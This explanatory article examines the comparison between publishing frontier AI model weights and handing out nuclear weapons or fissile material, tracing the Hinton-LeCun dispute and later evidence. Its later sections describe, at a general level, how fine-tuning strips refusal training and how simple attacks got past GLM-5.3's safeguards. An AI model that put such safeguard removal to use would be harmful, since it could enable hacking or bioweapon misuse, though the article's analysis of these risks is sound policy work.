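# The comparison between releasing frontier AI model weights and handing out nuclear weapons

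## What the comparison says and how it arose

Since 2023 several prominent researchers have compared publishing powerful AI models to selling nuclear weapons to the general public. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. His chief opponent on this point is Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta while it was publishing its Llama models for anyone to download. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio. Much of their disagreement is about what exactly a company gives away when it publishes a model.

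### Weights, safeguards and fissile material

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers in many small steps until the model predicts the next word of a text well. ChatGPT had 175 billion weights and was trained on several hundred billion words, according to *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. The model then went through two more rounds of training. In the first, it learned how to answer questions politely from many thousands of conversations between paid participants. In the second, thousands of people ranked its answers, and training steered it towards the ones they preferred. Russell wrote that without the second round, ChatGPT would be prone to give improper medical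 advice and to help with the development of bioweapons. The second round made such answers rarer but did not eliminate them.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Developers use it to make a model refuse harmful requests, and anyone else who has the weights can use it to remove those refusals.

Besides training a model to refuse requests, a developer can filter its inputs and outputs, monitor how customers use it, and close accounts. These further safeguards require a closed model, one whose weights stay on machines the developer controls. At the hearing for which Russell had written his testimony, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told senators that a company that controls its model can alter it after an incident or revoke a user's access. Once the company has released the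 model, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*). Even *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a defence of openness by Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own weights, describes release as irreversible.

In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone may download and run its weights, and reserves "open source" for the rarer models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Meta's Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are open-weight by this definition. Most people in the dispute say "open source" for both, so the term may mean either in their statements below.

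The basic design of a fission bomb has been public knowledge for decades. Most would-be bomb-makers still can't build one because they lack fissile material. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes industrial facilities that few states can build and that are hard to hide.

### Three different claims

Speakers have drawn at least three parallels between AI and nuclear technology, which are easily confused. One concerns the size of the danger and does not address who may hold a model's weights. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton topped the list of signatories, and Bengio, Russell and Amodei also signed. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks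 Revolutionized AI*, Hinton likewise said that an AI takeover would be like a nuclear war, in that everybody would lose.

Another parallel is with the regulation of nuclear power rather than with nuclear weapons. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a Senate forum that December, argued that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as the builders of nuclear power stations must. One can support this requirement while doubting that AI threatens extinction. Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, distinguished the regulatory analogy from the weapons analogy and called the extinction risk "hypothetical and unproven".

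Hinton and LeCun disagree about a narrower claim, that publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model is like handing out nuclear bombs, or the material for them, to anyone who wants them. The truth of this "release claim" depends on what strangers could do with the weights and whether anyone could take them back. Someone can believe that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war and still reject the release claim. Elon Musk did so in 2015. He had already called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he helped found OpenAI, which then promised to make its work available to everybody. Conversely, a downloadable model that enabled one person to kill a hundred thousand others would strongly support the release claim, even if it did not threaten humanity with extinction.

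### Early versions, 2015 to July 2023

OpenAI's founding prompted what is probably the earliest full statement of the comparison. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander opposed the new organisation's plans in *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay published on 17 December 2015. Alexander (2015) asks the reader to imagine that the elites of the 1920s foresee the atomic bomb and fear that one nation will monopolise it. They run their own secret bomb project and find that uranium is scarce enough to make a monopoly feasible. So they invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, though a slight mistake in assembly blows up the hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

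Alexander concluded that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should", but his reasoning differs a good deal from the argument Hinton later made. He worried about "Dr. Amoral", the careless researcher who downloads a careful colleague's work and switches it on before anybody has tested it. He was not much worried about villains, because he expected that nobody would control the first superintelligent machine. If a "Dr. Evil" managed to control it, he wrote, that would be cause for celebration. Alexander states the two assumptions behind his argument, which are that AI will go from below human ability to far above it very quickly and that it will be hard to control. He allowed that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness has a real benefit, since it keeps any one party from gaining too much power. He was also writing about research findings and designs, at a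 time when published weights of the modern sort were not yet at issue.

Model weights became an issue in early 2023, when Meta produced its first LLaMA model and it leaked onto the internet. Hinton objected almost at once, though without the nuclear comparison. He had recently left Google when he told Tech Monitor, after a lecture at Cambridge, that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things", and that it might be better for a few big companies, preferably in several countries, to develop the technology and the means of controlling it.

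By July people on both sides of the Atlantic were making the nuclear comparison. When Meta released Llama 2 that month, the British computer scientist Wendy Hall, co-chair of her government's AI review, said it was akin to "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called this "complete hyperbole", according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023). He said the existential warnings were about models that did not exist, and that the ones Meta was publishing were in many ways "quite stupid". This has some force as a reply to Hall about Llama 2, but it does not address the claim about releasing later, more capable models.

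A week later, on 25 July, Bengio told the senators that he had been a staunch advocate of open source throughout his career, and then quoted Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called the comparison "apt". So Hinton was using the comparison some months before the post on X that made it well known.

Russell took up the analogy a few minutes later and changed it. "To continue the nuclear analogy", he said, suppose a corporation sold enriched uranium in supermarkets, and a customer bought several pounds and made a bomb. Nobody would think that a warning on the packet against using more than three ounces in one place freed the company from liability. This explicit nuclear comparison about releasing models is easy to miss because Russell made it only aloud. His written testimony for the same hearing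 mentions nuclear power as an example of successful regulation and quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement. His December statement does the same, and adds that the availability of open-source models dramatically increases every risk he lists and that their safeguards are "trivially easy" to remove. Neither document compares weights to bombs or uranium.

The supermarket in Russell's version sells enriched uranium, which a buyer must still turn into a weapon, whereas Hinton had spoken of the bomb itself. Russell drew a conclusion about who should pay for the damage but did not, at that point, ask for a ban on open models.

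### Hinton against LeCun

The public quarrel began on X in the autumn of 2023 with a dispute over the extinction claim. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur who was campaigning against restrictions on open source, suggested that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction for their own ends. Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak about the threat. LeCun sided with Ng. In a post quoted by Business Insider, he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were unintentionally helping people who hoped to keep AI research "under lock and key". In another post, reported by VentureBeat, he wrote that some of the worried executives were sincere but wrong, and that they believed it was acceptable for them to build such systems but not for the populace to do so.

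LeCun then asked whether open source could have prevented Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, from taking over. Hinton replied sarcastically, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." He added that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys, "so it should all be OK". LeCun replied that AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", and that he failed to see the relevance of the analogy. Jain (2023) reported the exchange on 1 November in *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*, for the financial news site Benzinga.

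Hinton's post was a reductio. If wide distribution makes a dangerous technology safer because well-meaning people outnumber or outgun malicious ones, then it should make nuclear weapons safer too, and nobody believes that. LeCun replied by pointing to what AI is for, which did not quite address Hinton's argument. AI's purpose is a reason, perhaps a good one, to doubt that AI and bombs belong in the same category, but it does not settle what happens when everybody has the technology. To answer Hinton, LeCun needed to explain why the protection he expected from open AI would fail with nuclear weapons.

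The same mismatch recurred in February 2024 on a panel at the World AI Cannes Festival. Mark Brakel represented the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Wodecki (2024) reported in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* that Brakel said humanity had decided to handle certain technologies with care, and gave human cloning and "open source nuclear research" as examples. This is mainly a claim about regulation, though the second example also implies a claim about release. Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, objected that nuclear weapons are one specific application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. LeCun called the analogy "ridiculous" and repeated his line about wiping out cities. He said the important question was whether humanity would be better off with AI or without it.

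Both objections apply to the claim that AI in general resembles a nuclear weapon. They apply less well to Brakel's remark, because nuclear research is itself the wider technology Rossi spoke of. The two critics accepted regulating products and deployments, and opposed only regulating research. Published weights are hard to classify as one or the other, because some people who download them use them for research and others use them as a finished product.

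### Hinton's later versions, Lessig and Russell

On 9 February 2024, in the same week as the report from Cannes, Hinton spoke in Toronto at a conference of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. He said that open-sourcing big models is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio ...", a chain of shops that sold electronic parts to hobbyists. People quote this version most, but they tend to omit the next sentence, which gives his reason: "Bad actors can then fine-tune them for all sorts of bad things." Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, also reported that he thought slowing AI development was no longer feasible because the economic incentives were now too strong. He wanted regulators to stop the open release of large models instead.

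After Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the comparison gained an unexpected supporter in Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. Lessig founded Creative Commons, which provides free licences for sharing creative work, and sat on the boards of two leading organisations for software freedom and digital rights. "You basically have a bomb that you're making available for free", he said of open-weight models in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, adding that there is not necessarily any way to defuse it. He made the nuclear comparison explicit when answering the argument that open code has made ordinary software more secure and would do the same for AI. Nobody, he said, had proposed to protect the world from nuclear annihilation by giving every country the bomb.

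Lessig hedged this more than the quotation suggests. He thought current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and he believed that open models were the only way AI would reach much of the developing world. He said "maybe you wouldn't worry" if chips came with a switch that could shut down a dangerous model and developers could make safeguards that nobody could remove.

Hinton raised fine-tuning again in December 2024, when he was in Stockholm for the Nobel ceremonies. He said that AI would soon make it relatively easy to design something like the Covid virus, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos", and that companies make this much easier when they release the weights of large models for others to fine-tune. He called such releases "crazy", according to the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), and did not mention nuclear weapons.

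The following month he is said to have combined the two thoughts by likening the weights to fissile material, the scarce ingredient without which the rest of a bomb-maker's knowledge is useless. The remark is mostly repeated second-hand, and its exact wording is uncertain. It most likely comes from his long interview with the podcaster Curt Jaimungal, *Why the Godfather of AI Now Fears His Creation*, published on 18 January 2025. It resembles Russell's supermarket uranium comparison from eighteen months earlier and is more defensible than the Radio Shack line. Downloading a model does not give someone a weapon, but this comparison requires only that the weights be the part they could not have made themselves.

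Russell has since used a broader comparison. In November 2026 he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that open-weight models could within a year become a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. In the English summary, the Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he speaks of weapons in general and warns of users removing a model's safeguards and making biological weapons.

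## The argument for the comparison and the objections to it

### Hinton's argument step by step

Hinton has made his argument in pieces, in lectures, interviews and posts. Assembled, it has five steps:

1. Few people can build a nuclear bomb, because fissile material costs a great deal to produce and those who have it keep it to themselves.
2. The costly part of a harmful AI system is the trained model. Hinton puts the price of training one at $100 million to $1 billion, more than a criminal gang or a terrorist cell can pay.
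3. Fine-tuning a finished model for a harmful purpose costs very little by comparison.
4. So a company that publishes its weights removes the main constraint on people who want to misuse AI.
5. Nobody can undo the release, because the copies sit on machines the company doesn't control.

Karl Muth, who lectures at the University of Chicago, is an unexpected supporter of the opening step. In *Open-Source Nukes*, Muth (2025) argues that scarcity protects the world far better than secrecy, since knowledge spreads every year while uranium becomes no more common and not much easier to enrich. He concludes that governments should publish tested designs for low-yield fission weapons so that states seeking the bomb don't run dangerous experiments of their own. Muth is therefore serious about open-sourcing nuclear weapons, which Hinton proposed in jest, but his proposal depends on the uranium staying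 locked up.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a similar distinction in August 2026, on stage with Hinton and Ng. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that she said scientists publish nuclear physics openly while governments tightly control uranium. She was arguing that "open versus closed" is too crude a choice. On Hinton's view, research papers about training would correspond to the physics and the weights to the uranium.

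In this comparison, uranium enrichment corresponds to pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that to the roughly ninety per cent used in weapons takes halls of centrifuges. Pretraining a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) call this dependence on finite physical inputs the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

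A bomb-maker who has the uranium must still design the weapon, machine the metal, assemble the parts and deliver the bomb. In Hinton's comparison, the equivalent of this work is fine-tuning, which is far easier. But a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests is not yet a weapon. Someone who wants to start an epidemic must still obtain materials, succeed in a laboratory and spread the pathogen. Much less work remains for someone breaking into a bank's computers, because the attack is itself software. The parallel with fissile material is therefore closer for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, though cyberattacks are also less deadly.

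The argument depends most on its fourth step, the claim that the model is the *main* constraint. The equivalent claim is true for fission bombs, but for AI it doesn't follow from the cost of training. A would-be poisoner who couldn't afford to train a billion-dollar model might still be stopped by his lack of laboratory skill once he had one.

Hinton thinks designing viruses with AI is becoming easy. In a June 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that a small cult with a few million dollars might be able to design a whole set of them without any very skilled molecular biologist. Only evidence about what people can do with these models will show whether he is right.

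### What AI is for

Ng called the comparison "insane" because he thinks, as LeCun does, that AI and bombs have opposite purposes, according to Business Insider India's *Google Brain cofounder says comparing the risk of AI and nuclear weapons* (2023). LeCun has since repeated this objection and said he would still favour open-sourcing AI once it was powerful enough to affect humanity, according to TMTPost's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb*.

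Both men accept, however, that people can use a technology in ways its maker didn't intend. LeCun told the panel in Cannes that any powerful technology can serve good or bad ends, as Wodecki reported. The same is true of uranium, and in 2026 a podcast host compared AI to enriched uranium on those grounds when speaking to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Huang called the analogy "lousy and illogical" and said that continuing dialogue with researchers and with officials in China and elsewhere could prevent misuse, according to The National (2026). They were arguing about chip sales to China, and although dialogue might restrain a government, it can't restrain a stranger who has downloaded a model.

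LeCun has a better argument, which does address Hinton's joke about making nuclear weapons safer by sharing them. In January 2024 he told TIME that the most open policy would produce the fastest progress and so keep malicious users always behind. If somebody built a bad AI, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", much as societies have police and armies. AI does differ from nuclear weapons here, because an AI system can find and repair the flaw that another system would have exploited, whereas a bomb can disarm another bomb only by destroying it.

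The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open AI would abolish. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. This was an odd example, since few people outside the United States think wide access to guns has made Americans safer. His argument also depends on defence being about as quick as attack. Defenders can sometimes patch software that quickly, but a hospital can't protect its patients against a new virus in an afternoon.

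### General-purpose technology

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay by Horowitz and Kahn (2025) in the magazine AI Frontiers, gives a fuller version of Rossi's point in Cannes that a nuclear weapon is one application while AI has many. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that bombs remain the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics. AI, they argue, is useful in almost every industry and is not itself a weapon. It may make weapons of mass destruction easier to acquire, but they reply that having more physics PhDs does too, and "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons".

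Hinton has conceded the main premise. In the June 2025 interview he said the atomic bomb "was really only good for one thing", while AI would be magnificent in healthcare, education and almost any industry that has data, and he concluded that nobody will stop its development. This concession weakens the case for banning AI much more than the case for withholding weights, because a company can sell access to a general-purpose model worldwide and keep the weights to itself. Society would then lose only the added benefits of open weights, which is a real loss but far smaller than losing AI altogether. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, researchers and businesses value being able to run open models on their own machines, retrain and combine them, and usually pay less.

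In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Ng argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, governments should regulate its applications and not the technology itself. He compares a large model to a powerful electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can drive the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so he argues that it makes sense to regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons rather than motors.

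His own definitions make this hard to apply to published weights. He describes AI technology as a system that may still be in testing in a company's data centre, where end users cannot access it. It becomes an application when engineers build it into a product. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can build the application at home, and a regulator of applications has nobody to inspect. People can also ask a model for advice on what to do with it, which they cannot do with a motor.

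In a letter to his readers, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng also argued that AI, like electricity, has far more good uses than bad ones. This is very likely true, but it doesn't settle the matter if a single bad use could kill a great many people.

AI's generality also rules out a compromise that has worked with nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero point out that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly fifty countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Power stations need neither bomb-grade uranium nor reprocessed plutonium, so a supplier can support nuclear power without providing bomb material. Klyman and Piliero see no way to separate AI's uses like this, since a system that helps chemists synthesise drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. AI's many uses therefore mean that withholding weights gives up more benefits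 than withholding bombs, and also make it harder to release a version without the dangerous uses.

### Weights as information

Horowitz and Kahn's other main argument is about what economists call excludability, or how well the holder of a resource can keep others from using it. They describe non-proliferation as essentially an export cartel for nuclear materials, and a cartel works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. A trained model is software, which people can copy without limit.

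This explains well why one state will struggle to stop another from building AI. It applies less well to a company deciding what to do with a model it has just trained. The weights start as a file on the company's servers. Unless someone steals them, the company can exclude whomever it likes, and the weights become non-excludable only when it publishes them.

After publication, weights are harder to control than uranium in several ways. Inspectors can weigh uranium, a kilogram that one buyer has is unavailable to the next, and a bomb consumes its material when it explodes. Klyman and Piliero observe that intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing when reactors, centrifuges and scientists cross a border. The supermarket in Russell's version of the comparison would eventually run out of stock, and the police could visit its customers. None of these limits and checks helps contain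 a file that a million people have downloaded.

The ease of copying also weakens the case for controlling weights. A ban has to hold everywhere, because a single developer could defeat it by releasing a comparable model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and cites a British government estimate that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. An American company that withholds its weights may therefore delay the spread of such capabilities by only months, whereas uranium controls have delayed the spread of nuclear weapons by decades. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*,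 accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Hinton's side is right that a release is irreversible, and his opponents are right that weights would leak despite a ban, because information is easy to copy. Whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile depends on the danger. That is enough time for programmers to repair a good deal of software, but not to prepare a health system for an engineered pandemic.

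### Harm by degrees

Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms the position of the state that acquires it. Horowitz and Kahn call this a binary effect and contrast it with AI, whose value rises gradually with performance. Stanford CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* likens the danger from AI to a nuclear winter rather than to the sudden effects of an attack, and warns that treating AI and nuclear weapons alike encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, adds that the harm from a released model comes later, when individuals use it maliciously. She quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of such a capability, a point Hinton could accept because nobody has ever put nuclear weapons on sale.

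Gradual improvement in a model can still produce a sudden change in what one person can do. An engineered virus either spreads or doesn't, and a slightly better assistant may be enough to help an amateur past the last failed step. Nobody knows in advance which model that will be. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. There is no such figure for model weights, which makes the comparison a poor guide to where a regulator should set a limit, though it doesn't reduce the danger.

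LeCun has himself distinguished between current and future systems. He told TIME that current systems made bioweapons no easier to produce, citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and then said that future systems "are a different story". He favoured openness for those too, but on the basis of weighing risks against benefits. If the risk depends on the model, so does the truth of the comparison, and a speaker who applies it to "open source" in general leaves out the most important detail, which is the model being released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that policy should move away from a single choice between open and closed, and proposes tiers of release.

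### Who gains from closed models

Ng has argued since 2023 that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win regulation that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. In an August 2026 interview, he said that a company that has spent billions on a model finds it inconvenient when somebody gives away a comparable one, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). He said fear-mongering works when people liken AI to nuclear weapons, "an analogy that has no basis in fact" (The AI Corner).

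The incentive Ng describes is real, but a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Hinton has no model to protect, and he is as suspicious of the industry as Ng is. At the August 2026 event he said that AI companies had spent a lot of money persuading the public that regulation is a brake, when it is more like a steering wheel. Ng's side has interests too, and discounting everyone with a stake would leave few experts. Ng runs several AI ventures, as The AI Wire notes, and LeCun worked for Meta, which published Llama, when he first attacked the comparison.

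LeCun's argument about power does not depend on anyone's motives. In his keynote at the UN Open Source Week, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said that people will soon read nearly everything through AI assistants. He expects damage to languages, cultures and democracy if a handful of American and Chinese companies own those assistants. He compared limiting access to AI for security reasons with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". According to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he made the same comparison in Paris that June, when the US government was blocking foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Those models are closed, so his complaint there was about a state deciding who may use AI at all.

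The printing press is a flawed comparison as well. A press copies what somebody has already written, while a model can answer the reader's next question and help when an attempt fails. LeCun thinks this difference is small because he believes language models mostly repeat stored knowledge. But in the same speech he made an exception for mathematics and for coding, the skill a cyberattack requires, saying that models can "invent new things a little bit" there.

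The most concrete case for openness comes from Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents. He told the BBC World Service that dictators already have law firms, research units and design studios, while the activists who oppose them have very little (Human Rights Foundation's *HRF’s Chief Strategy Officer, Alex Gladstein, featured on BBC World Service* (2026)). A small model on a phone works without the internet, so activists can still use it when a government shuts the internet down. The foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* warns that corporate AI tools can expose activists to surveillance, censorship and account loss. In December 2026 the Journal of Democracy published Gladstein's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, which describes open-weight models as the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism.

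If, as Gladstein argues, a downloadable model gives an underfunded activist the research staff that only a state could afford, it gives Hinton's small cult the same. The foundation also writes that the latest open-weight models are all any activist needs, and that the newest frontier models don't improve personal agents much. If so, the argument from freedom is a strong reason to keep existing open models available but a weak reason to publish more capable ones.

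Still, people who make the nuclear comparison seldom mention that non-proliferation left nine states with nuclear weapons. Gibbons points out that in one of them the president alone may order their use. She thinks the analogy is helpful here because the heads of a few AI companies also make decisions that could harm millions. Stanley (2025), of the American Civil Liberties Union, asks whether language models will prove inherently centralised and authoritarian, like nuclear power, or more democratic, like solar power. If weights are like fissile material, the companies that withhold them hold a private stockpile. Hinton's position therefore requires public control of those companies, and at the August event he said that people like Musk and Mark Zuckerberg must not decide how governments regulate AI. The opposite position also has a gap, because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part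 2*, no law can leave every open release unrestricted and also deal with catastrophic risk.

### Whether objections to the extinction claim reach the release claim

Many critics argue against the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction and assume that refuting it also refutes the claim about weights. Ng's Senate statement, for example, disputes a widely reported "analogy between AI and nuclear weapons", which is evidently a reference to that sentence.

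Ng's main evidence against the comparison is a rough calculation of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century. He puts the chance that a leading system goes rogue at less than 1 in 1,000, the chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone at less than 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives a chance of less than 1 in 10 million. He calls the exercise hypothetical and his assumptions debatable.

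Even if every figure is right, the result has almost no bearing on releasing weights. The calculation starts with an AI system that adopts a bad goal, whereas Hinton's argument about release starts with a person who has one. To support his first figure, Ng remarks that today's AI is very good at avoiding accidental harms, "as opposed to malicious, expert adversary directed harms", but the latter are the harms at issue when a company publishes a model.

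Other parts of Ng's statement bear on release. He argues that if AI makes software flaws easier to find, defenders have the advantage, although he grants that a hostile state could outmatch a regional bank. On biological weapons, he observes that ChatGPT will tell anyone how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. This challenges the weakest point in Hinton's argument, the assumption that the model is the main constraint. If Ng is right that the laboratory work is also hard, the claim about release fails for biological weapons, whether or not AI threatens extinction.

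He also expects an early warning, arguing that well-funded pharmaceutical companies will be producing many cures cheaply before a terrorist group can make dangerous organisms cheaply. Such a warning would be more useful to the owner of a closed model, who could tighten its filters the same day, than to a company that had already published its weights and could only withhold the next ones.

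## Evidence on the facts in dispute

Since 2025, researchers have measured several of the things Hinton and his critics disagree about. Most of the good measurements concern hacking. Those on biology, where an attack could kill far more people, are fewer and harder to interpret.

### Whether safeguards survive release

If weights are like fissile material, anyone who obtains them should be able to undo the developer's safety measures. This is largely true of trained refusals. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, removed the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 and kept its general abilities. This has not changed much with newer models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. The institute's testers rarely needed to reverse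 it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they asked again a few times.

The Chinese company Z.ai took more precautions than most with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it launched in August 2026. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model, and that it added screening for risky requests, monitoring and trained refusals. Only the trained refusals come with a downloaded copy. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

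A more durable option is to keep dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also stayed largely ignorant when the researchers later tried to teach them the missing material, and resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of protection. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool, and the models tested were tiny by 2026 standards.

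Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, applied the idea to hacking in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the predecessor, Kimi K3. The new training would therefore have added about 57 percentage points, and the cuts reduced that gain by less than ten. Moonshot also reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, scored 85.7 per cent, higher than the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

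The cuts probably achieved so little for two reasons. First, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Leaving material out of this added training could not erase what K3 had already learned. Second, hacking is mostly programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a large program knows most of what it needs to exploit one, whereas the literature on dangerous pathogens is a more separate body of text. Klyman and Piliero's complaint that nobody can separate AI's good uses from its bad ones therefore seems right for hacking but somewhat too pessimistic for biology.

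Since safeguards can be removed, a developer can also measure how dangerous its model is without them. OpenAI did so before it published gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" level of danger. It was at most slightly better at biology than open models already available.

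This is a much better test than counting refusals, but its result can go out of date because further training may make the same model more capable. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further post-training, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. Two months later, there was a much more dangerous model built on the same base. Few criminals could have paid for the extra training, but a hostile government could have done it, starting from the published weights.

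### Marginal risk

The abilities of a model do not by themselves measure the harm of releasing it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks, closed models and the open models already in circulation. In its simplest form:

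marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm without them

Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a success does. Suppose that ten groups per decade try to start an epidemic, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and that a success kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is then 10,000 deaths per decade. A model that raises the chance to 2 per cent adds another 10,000 deaths, although 98 of every 100 attempts still fail. These figures are invented, but they show why a small amount of help matters so much in biology. For a fission bomb, selling the fissile material creates nearly all the risk, because without it the chance of success is close to zero.

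By this measure, every release lowers the marginal risk of the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro adds little for a hacker compared with DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek could have said something similar about whatever came before. A series of releases can add up to a large change even if each one is defensible on these terms.

GLM-5.3 is the best-studied case. Fasano and colleagues concluded that its lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledged that defenders can use the model too. GLM-5.3 built working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system, in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, did so in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*.

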